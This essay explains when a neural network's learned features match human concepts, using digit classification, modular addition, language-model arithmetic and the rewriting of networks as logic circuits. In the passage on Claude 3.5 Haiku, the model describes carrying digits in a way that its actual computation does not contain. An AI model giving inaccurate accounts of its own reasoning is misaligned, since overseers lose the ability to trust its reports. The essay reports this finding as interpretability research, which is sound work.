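# Why a neural network's learned features need not match human concepts, and when they do

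## What counts as a feature, a concept and a match between them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate quantities, which researchers call features. These features result from training, and nobody specifies them beforehand. People who want to understand a trained network, or to check that it gets its answers for good reasons, often try to describe its features in familiar words, such as "wheel" or "fur". Whether the words fit depends on the network and on what one means by a fit.

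The running example is a network that classifies an image of a single handwritten digit as 0–4 or 5–9. It never receives the digit itself as a label. Given an image of a 7, the network could correctly answer "5–9" with or without an internal quantity that singles out 7s. The task comes from Snyder and Vishwanath's *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (2020). They found individual digits among the intermediate steps of a logical circuit equivalent to the trained network. Judging such a finding requires definitions of a feature, a concept and a match between them.

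### The network and its training

The images come from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. The network receives each image as a list of 784 numbers. Snyder and Vishwanath use fully connected ReLU networks, which process this list in layers of units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written R(z) = max(0, z). The units in the next layer do the same with the outputs of the first. A hidden layer is one between the input and the output.

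Suppose one hidden unit has positive weights on the pixels near the top of the image and negative weights on those at the lower left. A 7 with a heavy top bar might produce a sum of 2.3, which the unit outputs unchanged. A 6, with its loop at the bottom, might produce a sum of −1.1, which the ReLU changes to 0. The final layer has a single unit without a ReLU. The network answers "5–9" if this unit's value N(x) for an image x is zero or more, and "0–4" otherwise.

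Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Snyder and Vishwanath use the cross-entropy loss. It turns N(x) into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−N(x))) that the digit is in 5–9, then adds −log p to the loss if the correct label is "5–9" and −log(1 − p) if it is "0–4". An output of 2 gives a probability of about 0.88, which adds 0.13 to the loss if the correct label is "5–9" and 2.13 if it is "0–4". Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The loss depends only on the output and the label, not on which digit the image shows, so a 7 and a 9 with the same output add the same amount.

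### Features and concepts as functions of the input

A feature is a function f(x) of the input image that the network computes on the way to its output. The output of a hidden unit is a feature, and so is a weighted sum that a later layer computes from the outputs of several units. Researchers often call such a weighted sum a direction. The activity of a layer with 100 units is a point in 100-dimensional space, the weights define a line through that space, and the sum measures how far along the line the point lies.

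Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He describes what concepts do and leaves open what they are. Concepts sort things (the Munich and the London metro both fall under "metro"), and they enable people to perform tasks, as a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has not met before. The sorting role allows a comparison with features. The concept "is a 7" becomes a function c(x) that equals 1 for images of a 7 and 0 for all others. A feature is also a function on these images, so one can compare the two image by image.

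Comparing a feature with a concept by their agreement on a set of images can miss a difference in meaning. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, recalls the distinction between a concept's extension, which is the collection of things that fall under it, and its meaning. Agreement on a set of images concerns the extension, and different concepts can share one. In MNIST, a feature that responds to "a top bar, a slanting stroke and no closed loop" would agree with "is a 7" on most images. Räz's example is a unit that responds to a region of a photograph where people find a plane, while the network may have picked up a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Freiesleben has a similar worry about collections of example images. If the basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, a researcher who looks for "basketball" may find "orange".

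Räz counts a concept's inferential relations as part of its meaning, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. A network where a feature for 7s pushes the output towards "5–9" captures one such relation, that 7 belongs to the upper half of the digits. The task does not require others, such as that seven is one more than six. Because of gaps like this, the philosopher Florian Boge, as Freiesleben reports, speaks of "functional concept proxies", structures that serve as a concept in certain contexts without capturing its full meaning.

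### Three grades of match

Even with "feature" and "concept" defined, researchers disagree about when a network represents a concept. Baker, Lange, Richmond and colleagues (2026), who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, write in *Use and usability* that there may be no single notion of representation that all of them could accept. They organise their inquiry around the use of a representation and its usability. The weakest and strongest matches between a feature and a concept differ in much the same way.

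The weakest grade of match is that the concept can be decoded from the hidden activity. For the 7, this means that a fairly simple rule, applied to the activity of a hidden layer, can tell images of 7s from other images. The usual test is a probe. A researcher runs many labelled images through the trained network, records one layer's activity, and trains a small classifier to predict from that activity whether the image shows a 7. If the probe does well on new images, the layer contains the information. Researchers dispute how much more one can conclude, since a classifier can also learn to pick out 7s from the raw pixels, before any network has processed them.

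A concept reaches the second grade when it has a unit or a direction of its own. A unit for 7s is active when the image shows a 7 and inactive otherwise. A direction for 7s is a weighted sum that takes one value for 7s and another, roughly constant, value for everything else. Researchers' basic test is to look at the images that activate a unit most, measure how well its activity lines up with human labels, or compute an artificial image that activates it as strongly as possible.

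An invented network shows how the first grade can hold without the second. Its last hidden layer has four units that store the digit in binary code, worth 8, 4, 2 and 1. For a 7 the first unit is off and the other three are on, since 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The output unit adds up the values and compares the total with 4.5, which gives the right answer for every digit. A probe can find the 7s without error by adding the last three units, subtracting the first and checking whether the result exceeds 2.5, since only a 7 reaches 3. Yet no unit stands for 7, because each of the three active units is also on for other digits. The probe's sum does not respond to 7 alone either. It is 2 for a 3, a 5 or a 6, 1 for a 1, a 2 or a 4, 0 for a 0 or a 9, and −1 for an 8. No weighted sum of the units can give the same value for all the other digits and a different value for 7. A 0 switches every unit off and so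 gives zero, so all the other digits except 7 would have to give zero as well. But 1, 2, 4 and 8 each switch on a single unit, so every weight would have to be zero, and then a 7 would also give zero.

For the third grade, the network must use the concept, meaning that its output depends on it. Researchers test this by intervening on the hidden activity, for instance by setting a unit to zero, and checking whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the concept. If a network has a unit for 7s that feeds the answer "5–9", switching the unit off should change the answer for 7s to "0–4" and leave the answers for 5, 6, 8 and 9 alone. Switching it on for an image of a 2 should produce "5–9".

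A unit can satisfy the second grade and fail this test. For example, a unit that is active only for 7s would be a perfect detector of 7s, but if all its outgoing weights were zero, switching it off would change nothing. A digit can also pass this test without having its own unit or direction, so the grades are not strictly ordered. In the binary network, replacing the activity for a 7 with the activity for a 3 changes the output from "5–9" to "0–4", although neither digit has a unit or a direction. Replacing it with the activity for a 9 would not change the output, because 7 and 9 have the same correct answer. An intervention in this task can therefore show something only if it moves the digit across the boundary between 4 and 5.

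### Freiesleben's criteria and what he concludes from them

Many researchers do not specify which grade they are claiming. Freiesleben complains that machine-learning researchers are vague about what it means to represent a learned human concept, and so offer anecdotes instead of testable hypotheses. He criticizes a line of reasoning he finds widespread in the field. It holds that networks now do tasks that only people could do before, and that people rely on concepts for these tasks, so the networks must have developed the same concepts and must store them somewhere, perhaps one per unit.

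Freiesleben proposes two conditions. A part U of a model represents a learned concept C if U is active together with instances of C, which he calls coactivation, and if removing or manipulating U removes or changes C's functional role in the prediction. A part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network could no longer solve sums it solved before. A "part" may be a combination of variables, so a direction qualifies as well as a unit. Coactivation comes close to the second grade of match, and the condition on functional role comes close to the third. As worded, the first condition is too easy to meet, because a unit that is active on every image coactivates with every concept. In practice he judges units more strictly, using a score that falls when a unit responds to inputs outside the concept.

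That score comes from network dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues published in 2017. People mark the regions of photographs that show a given concept, and the researchers compare these with the regions where a channel of the network is most active. A channel is a set of units that apply the same weights at different places in the image. The score is the overlap of the two regions divided by their union. Freiesleben finds the results weak. The best examples reach 0.30, the threshold for counting a channel as a detector is 0.04, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any channel. In one network, up to 37 channels match "airplane".

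The figure of 0.30 is better than it sounds, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share nearly half their area. But regions of equal size can pass the threshold while sharing less than 8% of their area, so a count of "detectors" based on that threshold is weak evidence that features match human concepts.

Freiesleben also draws on a follow-up by Bolei Zhou and colleagues, in which removing units lowered performance on a class by around 8% on average and by 50% in an extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm to the recognition of airplanes. This is the weakest step in his case. If many units do the same work, the network can lose any one of them and still depend on the group, and he cites no experiment that removed the whole group. Better support comes from Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who added a term to the training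 loss to control how selectively units respond to single classes. Discouraging selectivity could improve performance, and enforcing it made performance worse. So a network does not need units for single classes to do its task well.

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably do not represent human concepts in individual units. He lists Räz among those who find the evidence for such units compelling, but Räz is more cautious and writes that concepts have distributed representations, not only local ones. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) likewise describes artificial neurons as mostly polysemantic, meaning they respond to a mixture of unrelated things or to nothing that people can interpret. Freiesleben has kept to his thesis. His essay is now a chapter of *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (2026), edited by Durán and Pozzi, and on his *Research* page he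 summarises it as an argument against the view that individual units "represent unique human concepts". This argument does not rule out that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space or as other patterns spread over many units.

Freiesleben finds mixed evidence on whether networks learn human concepts at all. A network that tells sweaters from shoes could rely on shape, which defines the two classes, or on other cues that people use, such as shoelaces. It could also rely on a fabric texture that predicts "sweater" well but that people ignore, or on an accident of the dataset, such as the background. Researchers can often reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, which suggests to Freiesleben that the features are not all accidents of one dataset. Probes and related tests indicate that some features match human concepts, for instance that a network relies on colours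 to classify fire engines. But networks can misclassify an image after a change too small for people to notice, even though people still classify it easily. He concludes that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts. This conclusion mostly concerns networks trained on labelled data, because many techniques for studying representations focus on them, and he thinks generative models are more promising for finding concepts. He also speculates that, for prediction alone, the useful concepts that people do not use probably outnumber the ones they do.

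## Why training does not require human concepts

A network can sort digits into 0–4 and 5–9 without error and still have no feature that matches an individual digit. If the loss depends only on the network's output and the label, many different internal computations give the same output, and nothing else in training refers to human concepts, then a network can reach a low loss whether or not its features match those concepts. Successful training therefore does not guarantee a match. This argument does not establish how often matches occur, because training may still tend to produce them.

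The cross-entropy loss in the running example meets the premise about the loss by definition. Many training procedures also use weight decay, which penalises large weights. Training then depends on the weights as well as the output, but the penalty depends only on the size of the weights. A weight of 0.5 adds the same penalty in a detector for 7s as in a feature nobody has a word for.

### Different computations behind the same output

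Suppose a hidden layer has 100 units. If two of them swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds the same products in a different order, so the output does not change. The units can be arranged in 100! ways, which is a 158-digit number. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and its constant, and halving its outgoing weights, also leaves the output unchanged. The activation function R satisfies R(cz) = cR(z) for any positive c, so a unit that gave 2.3 for some input now gives 4.6, and the halved outgoing weights cancel the increase.

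Moving or rescaling neurons shows that many sets of weights can give the same output, but this is weak evidence that training does not require human concepts, because a neuron that detects 7s still detects them afterward. Stronger evidence is that networks can give the same answers while keeping different distinctions between the digits.

If a hidden layer's activity depends only on which digit an image shows, the layer in effect sorts the ten digits into groups, with digits in the same group producing the same activity. There are 115,975 ways to group ten digits. If a group contains both 4 and 5, no later layer can separate them, so the network must get one of them wrong. If no group mixes the two halves (0–4 and 5–9), the network can answer perfectly, provided that its later layers are flexible enough to assign the right answer to each group. The five digits in each half can be grouped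 in 52 ways, so 52 × 52 = 2,704 of the groupings allow a perfect answer.

One of the 2,704 groupings has only two groups, 0–4 and 5–9, and discards everything except the answer. Another keeps all ten digits separate. Others fall in between, such as {0}, {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 8, 9} and {7}. The 7 has a group to itself in 780 of them, since the other four digits of its half allow 15 groupings and 52 × 15 = 780. These counts are not probabilities, because nothing suggests that training picks a grouping at random. They also cover only what one can decode from the layer, not how the layer represents it. For example, the network that stores digits in binary code keeps all ten separate but has no unit or direction for 7.

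Real features need not be the same for every image of a digit. A unit with positive weights near the top of the image may respond to 7s and 5s with a heavy top bar but not to a 7 with a faint one. Other units may respond to slant or stroke thickness. If a summary can differ between two images of the same digit, even twenty images, two of each digit, can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways.

### The objection from simplicity

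Training is more likely to produce some of these possibilities than others. If it tends to produce simple and efficient solutions, and if human concepts are efficient for any learner, learned features could often match human concepts even though the loss does not require it.

There is good evidence that networks favour simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions that give a yes/no answer for each of the 128 combinations of seven yes/no inputs. There are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. The researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function resulted. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, measured by how much its list of 128 answers could be compressed. They also trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested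 them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and choosing among them at random does no better than chance on the rest. The trained networks did much better when the target function was simple. When the researchers weakened the preference for simplicity by starting from more widely spread weights, the networks did significantly worse on the simpler targets.

This preference, however, applies to the function from inputs to outputs, not to the steps between them. All 2,704 groupings permit the same correct answers, so this measure of complexity cannot favour one over another. The objection requires a preference for simple internal computations. *Deep learning as program synthesis* hypothesises that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple algorithms composed of reusable parts, but concedes that the evidence does not establish a consistent bias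 towards simplicity. Even if the hypothesis is right, its prediction for the digits is unclear. The two-group summary is the simplest to store, but the easiest way to compute it from the pixels may be to recognise individual digits first.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a more general reason to expect matches, the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, for most systems, only a summary much smaller than the full detail matters at a distance, and these summaries are the concepts that people typically use. Under the hypothesis, a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same summaries. For example, the exact distribution of ink in a 7 in the address on an envelope has almost no effect beyond the paper, but the digit determines which house the letter reaches. A learner that predicts where letters go would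 therefore do well to represent the digit without the details of the ink.

Critics have attacked both the hypothesis and the research built on it. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner separate the claim that many learners acquire similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. They write out proofs for several of his theoretical results but criticise the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis itself and points to a similar post, *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. The envelope example illustrates this dependence on the observer. The digit matters to the postal service, but the loss in the running example depends only on which half the digit falls in. For a learner with that single task, the summary of what matters has two values, not ten.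 A weaker hypothesis would be only that useful concepts are few and include people's concepts, but two learners might still choose different ones.

Researchers can test such claims by measuring how similar a network's features are to human concepts, or by working out the network's whole computation and comparing it with the way people do the same task. They have come unusually close to working out the whole computation for networks that do modular addition.

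### How a network adds on a circle

In modular addition, the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. A person would normally add the two numbers and subtract the modulus if the sum is at least that large.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, and nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer the other pairs correctly too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

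Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. Let P be the modulus, choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and set w = 2πk/P. The network represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle wa. It represents b in the same way. The middle layers then combine these values according to two identities from school trigonometry:

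cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The results are the coordinates of the point at the angle w(a + b). Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights, so the last step is a weighted sum. For a prime modulus P such as 113, the score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of P, which makes c the correct answer. The network does not have to check whether a + b exceeds P, because an extra P adds k full turns and leads back to the same point.

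For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency k = 1, each number is 51.4° further around the circle than the one before, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their sum is 462.9°, which is 102.9° after subtracting a full turn, the position of 2. The modulus 7 allows three different frequencies, which give the candidate answers the following scores.

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Average |
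|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.17 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.17 |

With a single frequency, the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best answer. Averaging all three frequencies raises that lead to 1.17, because each one gives high scores to different wrong answers. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015, so a network benefits from combining several.

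The network of Nanda and colleagues uses five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The network therefore uses these features, so they meet the third grade of match if they count as human concepts. By Freiesleben's definition they probably do, since mathematicians use sines and cosines and can explain them to each other. But people do not use these concepts to do this task. A researcher who looked only for a feature such as "the sum is at least 113" would have been looking for a step that the algorithm does not contain.

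The case also supports part of the objection, because training did favour one kind of internal computation over another. The features it favoured were still not the ones people would use. The network had already fitted the training pairs by memorising them before it generalised, so a better fit cannot explain why it went on to the trigonometric solution. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also distinguishes memorising from generalising circuits in such networks, and conjectures that only these two families matter for the loss. Nanda and colleagues found that grokking did not occur without regularisation, a method such as weight decay that discourages some solutions regardless of how well they fit the data.

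### Why the largest margin requires sines and cosines

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that such a preference can determine the features of a simpler network. The network has one hidden layer, whose units square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Each unit has a weight u_a for each possible first number a and a weight v_b for each possible second number b. It computes (u_a + v_b)² and multiplies the result by a separate output weight for each candidate answer. The square equals u_a² + 2u_a v_b + v_b². If u and v follow cosine waves, the middle term supplies the product cos(wa) cos(wb), which the trigonometric identities require.

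The proof concerns the margin, which is the smallest lead in score that the correct answer has over the best wrong answer across all pairs of numbers. Doubling all weights in this network multiplies every score by eight, so margins are comparable only between networks whose weights have the same overall size. An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues implies that, as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the networks that minimize the sum of training loss and penalty approach the largest possible margin.

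Morwani and colleagues showed that in a network with the largest margin and at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, where p is the modulus, the weights of each unit follow waves of a single frequency, and every frequency occurs in at least one unit. Using every frequency helped in the example with modulus 7, where averaging all three raised the lead from 0.38 to 1.17.

The proof is difficult because the smallest lead depends on all units at once. Morwani and colleagues therefore started with an easier quantity, the average lead over all pairs of numbers, using an average over the wrong answers instead of the best one. Each unit adds separately to this quantity, so they could look for the units that contribute most for their size, which turned out to be single-frequency waves. They then combined such units into a network in which every pair has the same lead over every wrong answer, as in the last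 column of the table. In that network, the smallest lead equals the average lead. Since no network's smallest lead can exceed its average lead, and no network of that size has a higher average, none can have a larger margin.

Other weights solve the task exactly without single-frequency waves, but with a smaller margin. The theorem thus confirms that different computations can give the same answers, and it explains, without using human concepts, why training should favor one kind. However, it assumes squaring units and training on all pairs, and it describes the network with the largest margin without proving that gradient descent finds it. In the paper's experiments, networks with squaring units did reach the predicted margin. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied fits the theorem less well, because it uses only five of 56 possible frequencies.

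### A second algorithm for the same sums

Even the preference for circles leaves room for different computations. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Some used the procedure described above, which they call the clock. Others used one they call the pizza. Both represent numbers as points on circles, but the pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the points for a and b, inside the circle. The midpoint has the coordinates

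cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

For a given sum, all midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line. The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) may be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. The network removes this ambiguity with an absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute as |x| = R(x) + R(−x). The score for a candidate c becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on a − b.

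This factor makes the pizza formula unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though their sums are 8 and 10. Networks reduce the problem by using several circles, which place different pairs opposite each other. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs and three circles for 91.4%. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles, the pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

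The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, for which attention is useful, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values. Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the two when they changed the strength of attention or the width of the network but kept the sums to be learned the same. This supports the premise about internal computations more strongly than swapped or rescaled units do, because training itself produced different procedures. A probe that finds a circle in the first layer would not reveal which algorithm a network uses.

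At a more abstract level, the procedures may still be the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. Roughly, each frequency narrows down the answer, and several together single it out. On this account, two networks can share a general procedure but use different features to carry it out.

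Whether researchers find a human concept in a network also depends on which concepts they try. Earlier work on multiplication modulo a prime found that networks used all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the wrong choice of Fourier transform. The usual transform, which splits a pattern into waves, suits addition. With the version that suits multiplication, only a few frequencies stood out, and the network turned out to use discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Mathematicians already knew this concept, but the earlier failure to find it had looked like evidence that the network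 used no tidy concept.

### Addition in language models

The small networks were trained only on isolated symbols. Language models learn from text in which people write numbers, add them and explain how they did it, so one might expect their features to be closer to human concepts.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number on a generalised helix. The helix combines a straight line, along which numbers increase, with circles on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position. For 36 + 59, six tenths of a turn plus nine tenths makes one and a half turns, which ends at the position of numbers ending in 5.

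To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on a sum such as 36 + 59 and recorded its activity at the first number. They then gave it a sum with a different first number and replaced its activity at that number with the helix's approximation of the recorded activity. If the helix contains what the model uses, the score for the first sum's answer, 95, should rise. It rose by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the recorded activity itself and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

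Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm, but the evidence for the helical representation is stronger than the evidence for the algorithm. They could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. For some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix explained less of the models' activity than a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions, so the models may represent numbers in other ways too.

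In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described in the Transformer Circuits Thread how another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum's rough size, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other computes the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95.

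The last-digit features match the addition table for one-digit numbers that people learn. The model also uses them outside sums. In an academic citation, the feature for "6 plus 9" helped to predict the year 1995 from a journal's volume number, 36, and the year before the journal was founded, 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8 as the sum of 9 and 9 does. The rest of the procedure differs from school arithmetic. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but they found no such steps in its computation. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums through a separate process.

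### Human concepts in the labels and the text

These models cast doubt on the premise that nothing else in training refers to human concepts. Gradient descent and weight decay do not, but the training data may. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stand out in GPT-J, although ten has no special status in ordinary addition and people could just as well count in twelves. The periods cannot come from the digits within a number, because each number up to 361 is a single symbol in the model's input. The likely source is the way people use numbers in text. The period of 100 is weaker evidence, since Kantamneni and Tegmark chose it partly because our number system has base 10. In the network trained on addition modulo 113, without any human text, the five frequencies repeat about every 8.1, 3.2, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.2 steps. The comparison is imperfect, because a circle of 113 numbers has no exact period of 10, but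 nothing in that network's training favored an approximate one.

Labels also carry human concepts, and they can either force a network's features to match those concepts or leave the match open. Someone labeling an image "0–4" or "5–9" has to know which digit it shows, but the label records only whether the digit is below 5. If the labels named all ten digits, a perfect network would have to distinguish all ten, which allows only one of the 115,975 possible groupings. Labels for the five pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9 would allow 32, because the network could group or separate the two digits in each pair. The labels in the running example allow 2,704, so one has to examine the trained network to learn which digits it distinguishes before answering. In tasks that combine several digits, a network may even misidentify digits and still fit every label.

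## Rewriting a trained network as a logical circuit

Snyder and Vishwanath convert a trained ReLU network into a logical circuit, which breaks the network's computation into steps that one can inspect. The smallest parts of the circuit are linear tests, each of which is true when a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant is at least zero. ANDs and ORs combine these tests into intermediate classifiers, which give a yes or no for each input, and then combine those into the network's answer. The circuit computes whether the network's output N(x) is at least zero, but not the value of N(x). Its answer is correct for every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

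### Turning maxima into ORs

One can write a ReLU unit's choice between its sum z and 0 with a switch μ that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

R(z) = max over μ of μz

If the next layer multiplies this output by a positive weight such as 3, the result is still a maximum, the larger of 3z and 0. A weight of −3 turns the maximum into a minimum, because −3R(z) is the smaller of −3z and 0. We write the switch in a minimum as τ, so −3R(z) = min over τ of −3τz. With every switch fixed, the network only multiplies by weights and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input. The whole network is therefore a combination of maxima and minima of linear functions.

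Proposition 1 in the paper turns such a combination into logic:

[max_α min_β f(α, β) ≥ 0] ⇔ OR_α AND_β [f(α, β) ≥ 0]

Here f gives a number for each α in one set and β in another, and the square brackets enclose a statement that is true or false. OR_α requires what follows to hold for at least one α, and AND_β requires it to hold for every β. Both sides are true exactly when some α keeps f at zero or above for every β. Suppose f takes the values 3 and −1 for one α and 2 and 5 for another. The minima are −1 and 2, and the larger is 2, so the left side is true. The right side is also true, because f is never negative for the second α.

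### Two networks with one input

Take a network with a single number x as its input and two hidden units:

N(x) = R(x − 1) + R(−x − 1) − 1

Both output weights are positive, so the formula contains only maxima and the circuit only ORs. A second network has the same hidden units, but the signs of its output weights and constant are reversed:

N(x) = 1 − R(x − 1) − R(−x − 1)

It contains only minima, so its circuit contains only ANDs. Two switches allow four on/off patterns, and each pattern gives one linear test.

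| Pattern | Test in the first network | Test in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 ≥ 0, never true | 1 ≥ 0, always true |
| (1, 0) | x − 2 ≥ 0, or x ≥ 2 | 2 − x ≥ 0, or x ≤ 2 |
| (0, 1) | −x − 2 ≥ 0, or x ≤ −2 | x + 2 ≥ 0, or x ≥ −2 |
| (1, 1) | −3 ≥ 0, never true | 3 ≥ 0, always true |

A statement that is never true can be dropped from an OR, and one that is always true can be dropped from an AND. The first network therefore computes "x ≥ 2 OR x ≤ −2", and the second computes "x ≤ 2 AND x ≥ −2".

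### The theorem for any depth

Larger networks mix positive and negative weights and have several layers. Let d be the number of hidden layers. The weights A_l and constants b_l turn the outputs of hidden layer l into the sums that the next layer receives, and A_0 and b_0 do the same for the input x. Write A_l⁺ for the positive weights, with zeros in the other places, and A_l⁻ for the sizes of the negative ones, so that A_l = A_l⁺ − A_l⁻. The lists μ_l and τ_l contain one switch for each unit in layer l, and multiplying by such a list keeps the sums of the units that are on and sets the others to zero. Starting from P_0(x) = b_0 + A_0 x, one builds up a function layer by layer:

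P_l(μ, τ, x) = b_l + A_l⁺ μ_l P_(l−1)(μ, τ, x) − A_l⁻ τ_l P_(l−1)(τ, μ, x)

In the last term μ and τ trade places, because a negative weight turns all the maxima behind it into minima and the other way round. Theorem 1 holds for every fully connected ReLU network:

N(x) = max_μ_d min_τ_d … max_μ_1 min_τ_1 P_d(μ, τ, x)

[N(x) ≥ 0] ⇔ OR_μ_d AND_τ_d … OR_μ_1 AND_τ_1 [P_d(μ, τ, x) ≥ 0]

The first line holds because P_d equals N(x) when both μ and τ match the network's actual on/off pattern for the input x. Changing μ from that pattern never raises the value, and changing τ never lowers it. The second line follows from the first by applying Proposition 1 once per layer.

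The circuit in Theorem 1 is far too large to write down. A network with 100 hidden units has 2^100 conceivable patterns, about 10^30. Theorem 2 reduces the number by keeping only the patterns that occur at the decision boundary, where N(x) = 0.

In the first example, the boundary consists of the points 2 and −2. At x = 2, the first unit receives 1 and is on, while the second receives −3 and is off, so the pattern is (1, 0). At x = −2, the pattern is (0, 1). The pattern (0, 0) occurs only between −1 and 1, where the output is always −1. No input produces (1, 1), since x would have to be both above 1 and below −1. Theorem 2 allows the circuit to omit (0, 0) and (1, 1), which leaves "x ≥ 2 OR x ≤ −2".

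This step preserves the sign of the network's output but not its numerical value. At x = 0, the two remaining functions, x − 2 and −x − 2, have a maximum of −2, while N(0) is −1. The label is unchanged because it depends only on the sign. The proof uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities, to show that the dropped tests are redundant. In an OR, for instance, whenever a dropped test would be true, a test from some boundary pattern is also true.

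### What the circuits look like in two dimensions

Snyder and Vishwanath first applied the method to points in a plane. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, to train networks with three, six and nine hidden layers on three increasingly complex datasets. The largest network has 1,743 parameters. A figure caption in the paper gives roughly 700,000, but this matches the network's VC dimension, which the paper puts at 709,558. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines in the plane, far below the bound for the nine-layer network with all its possible weights.

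When a straight line could separate the data, training used almost none of this capacity, and networks of every depth became linear classifiers, with rare exceptions. Only two of the nine-layer network's 167 on/off patterns occurred at the boundary, so the boundary could bend slightly where the two met. When the researchers added noisy points to the training data, the same architecture learned a more complicated boundary that still fitted the original points perfectly, so the extra complexity came from the data.

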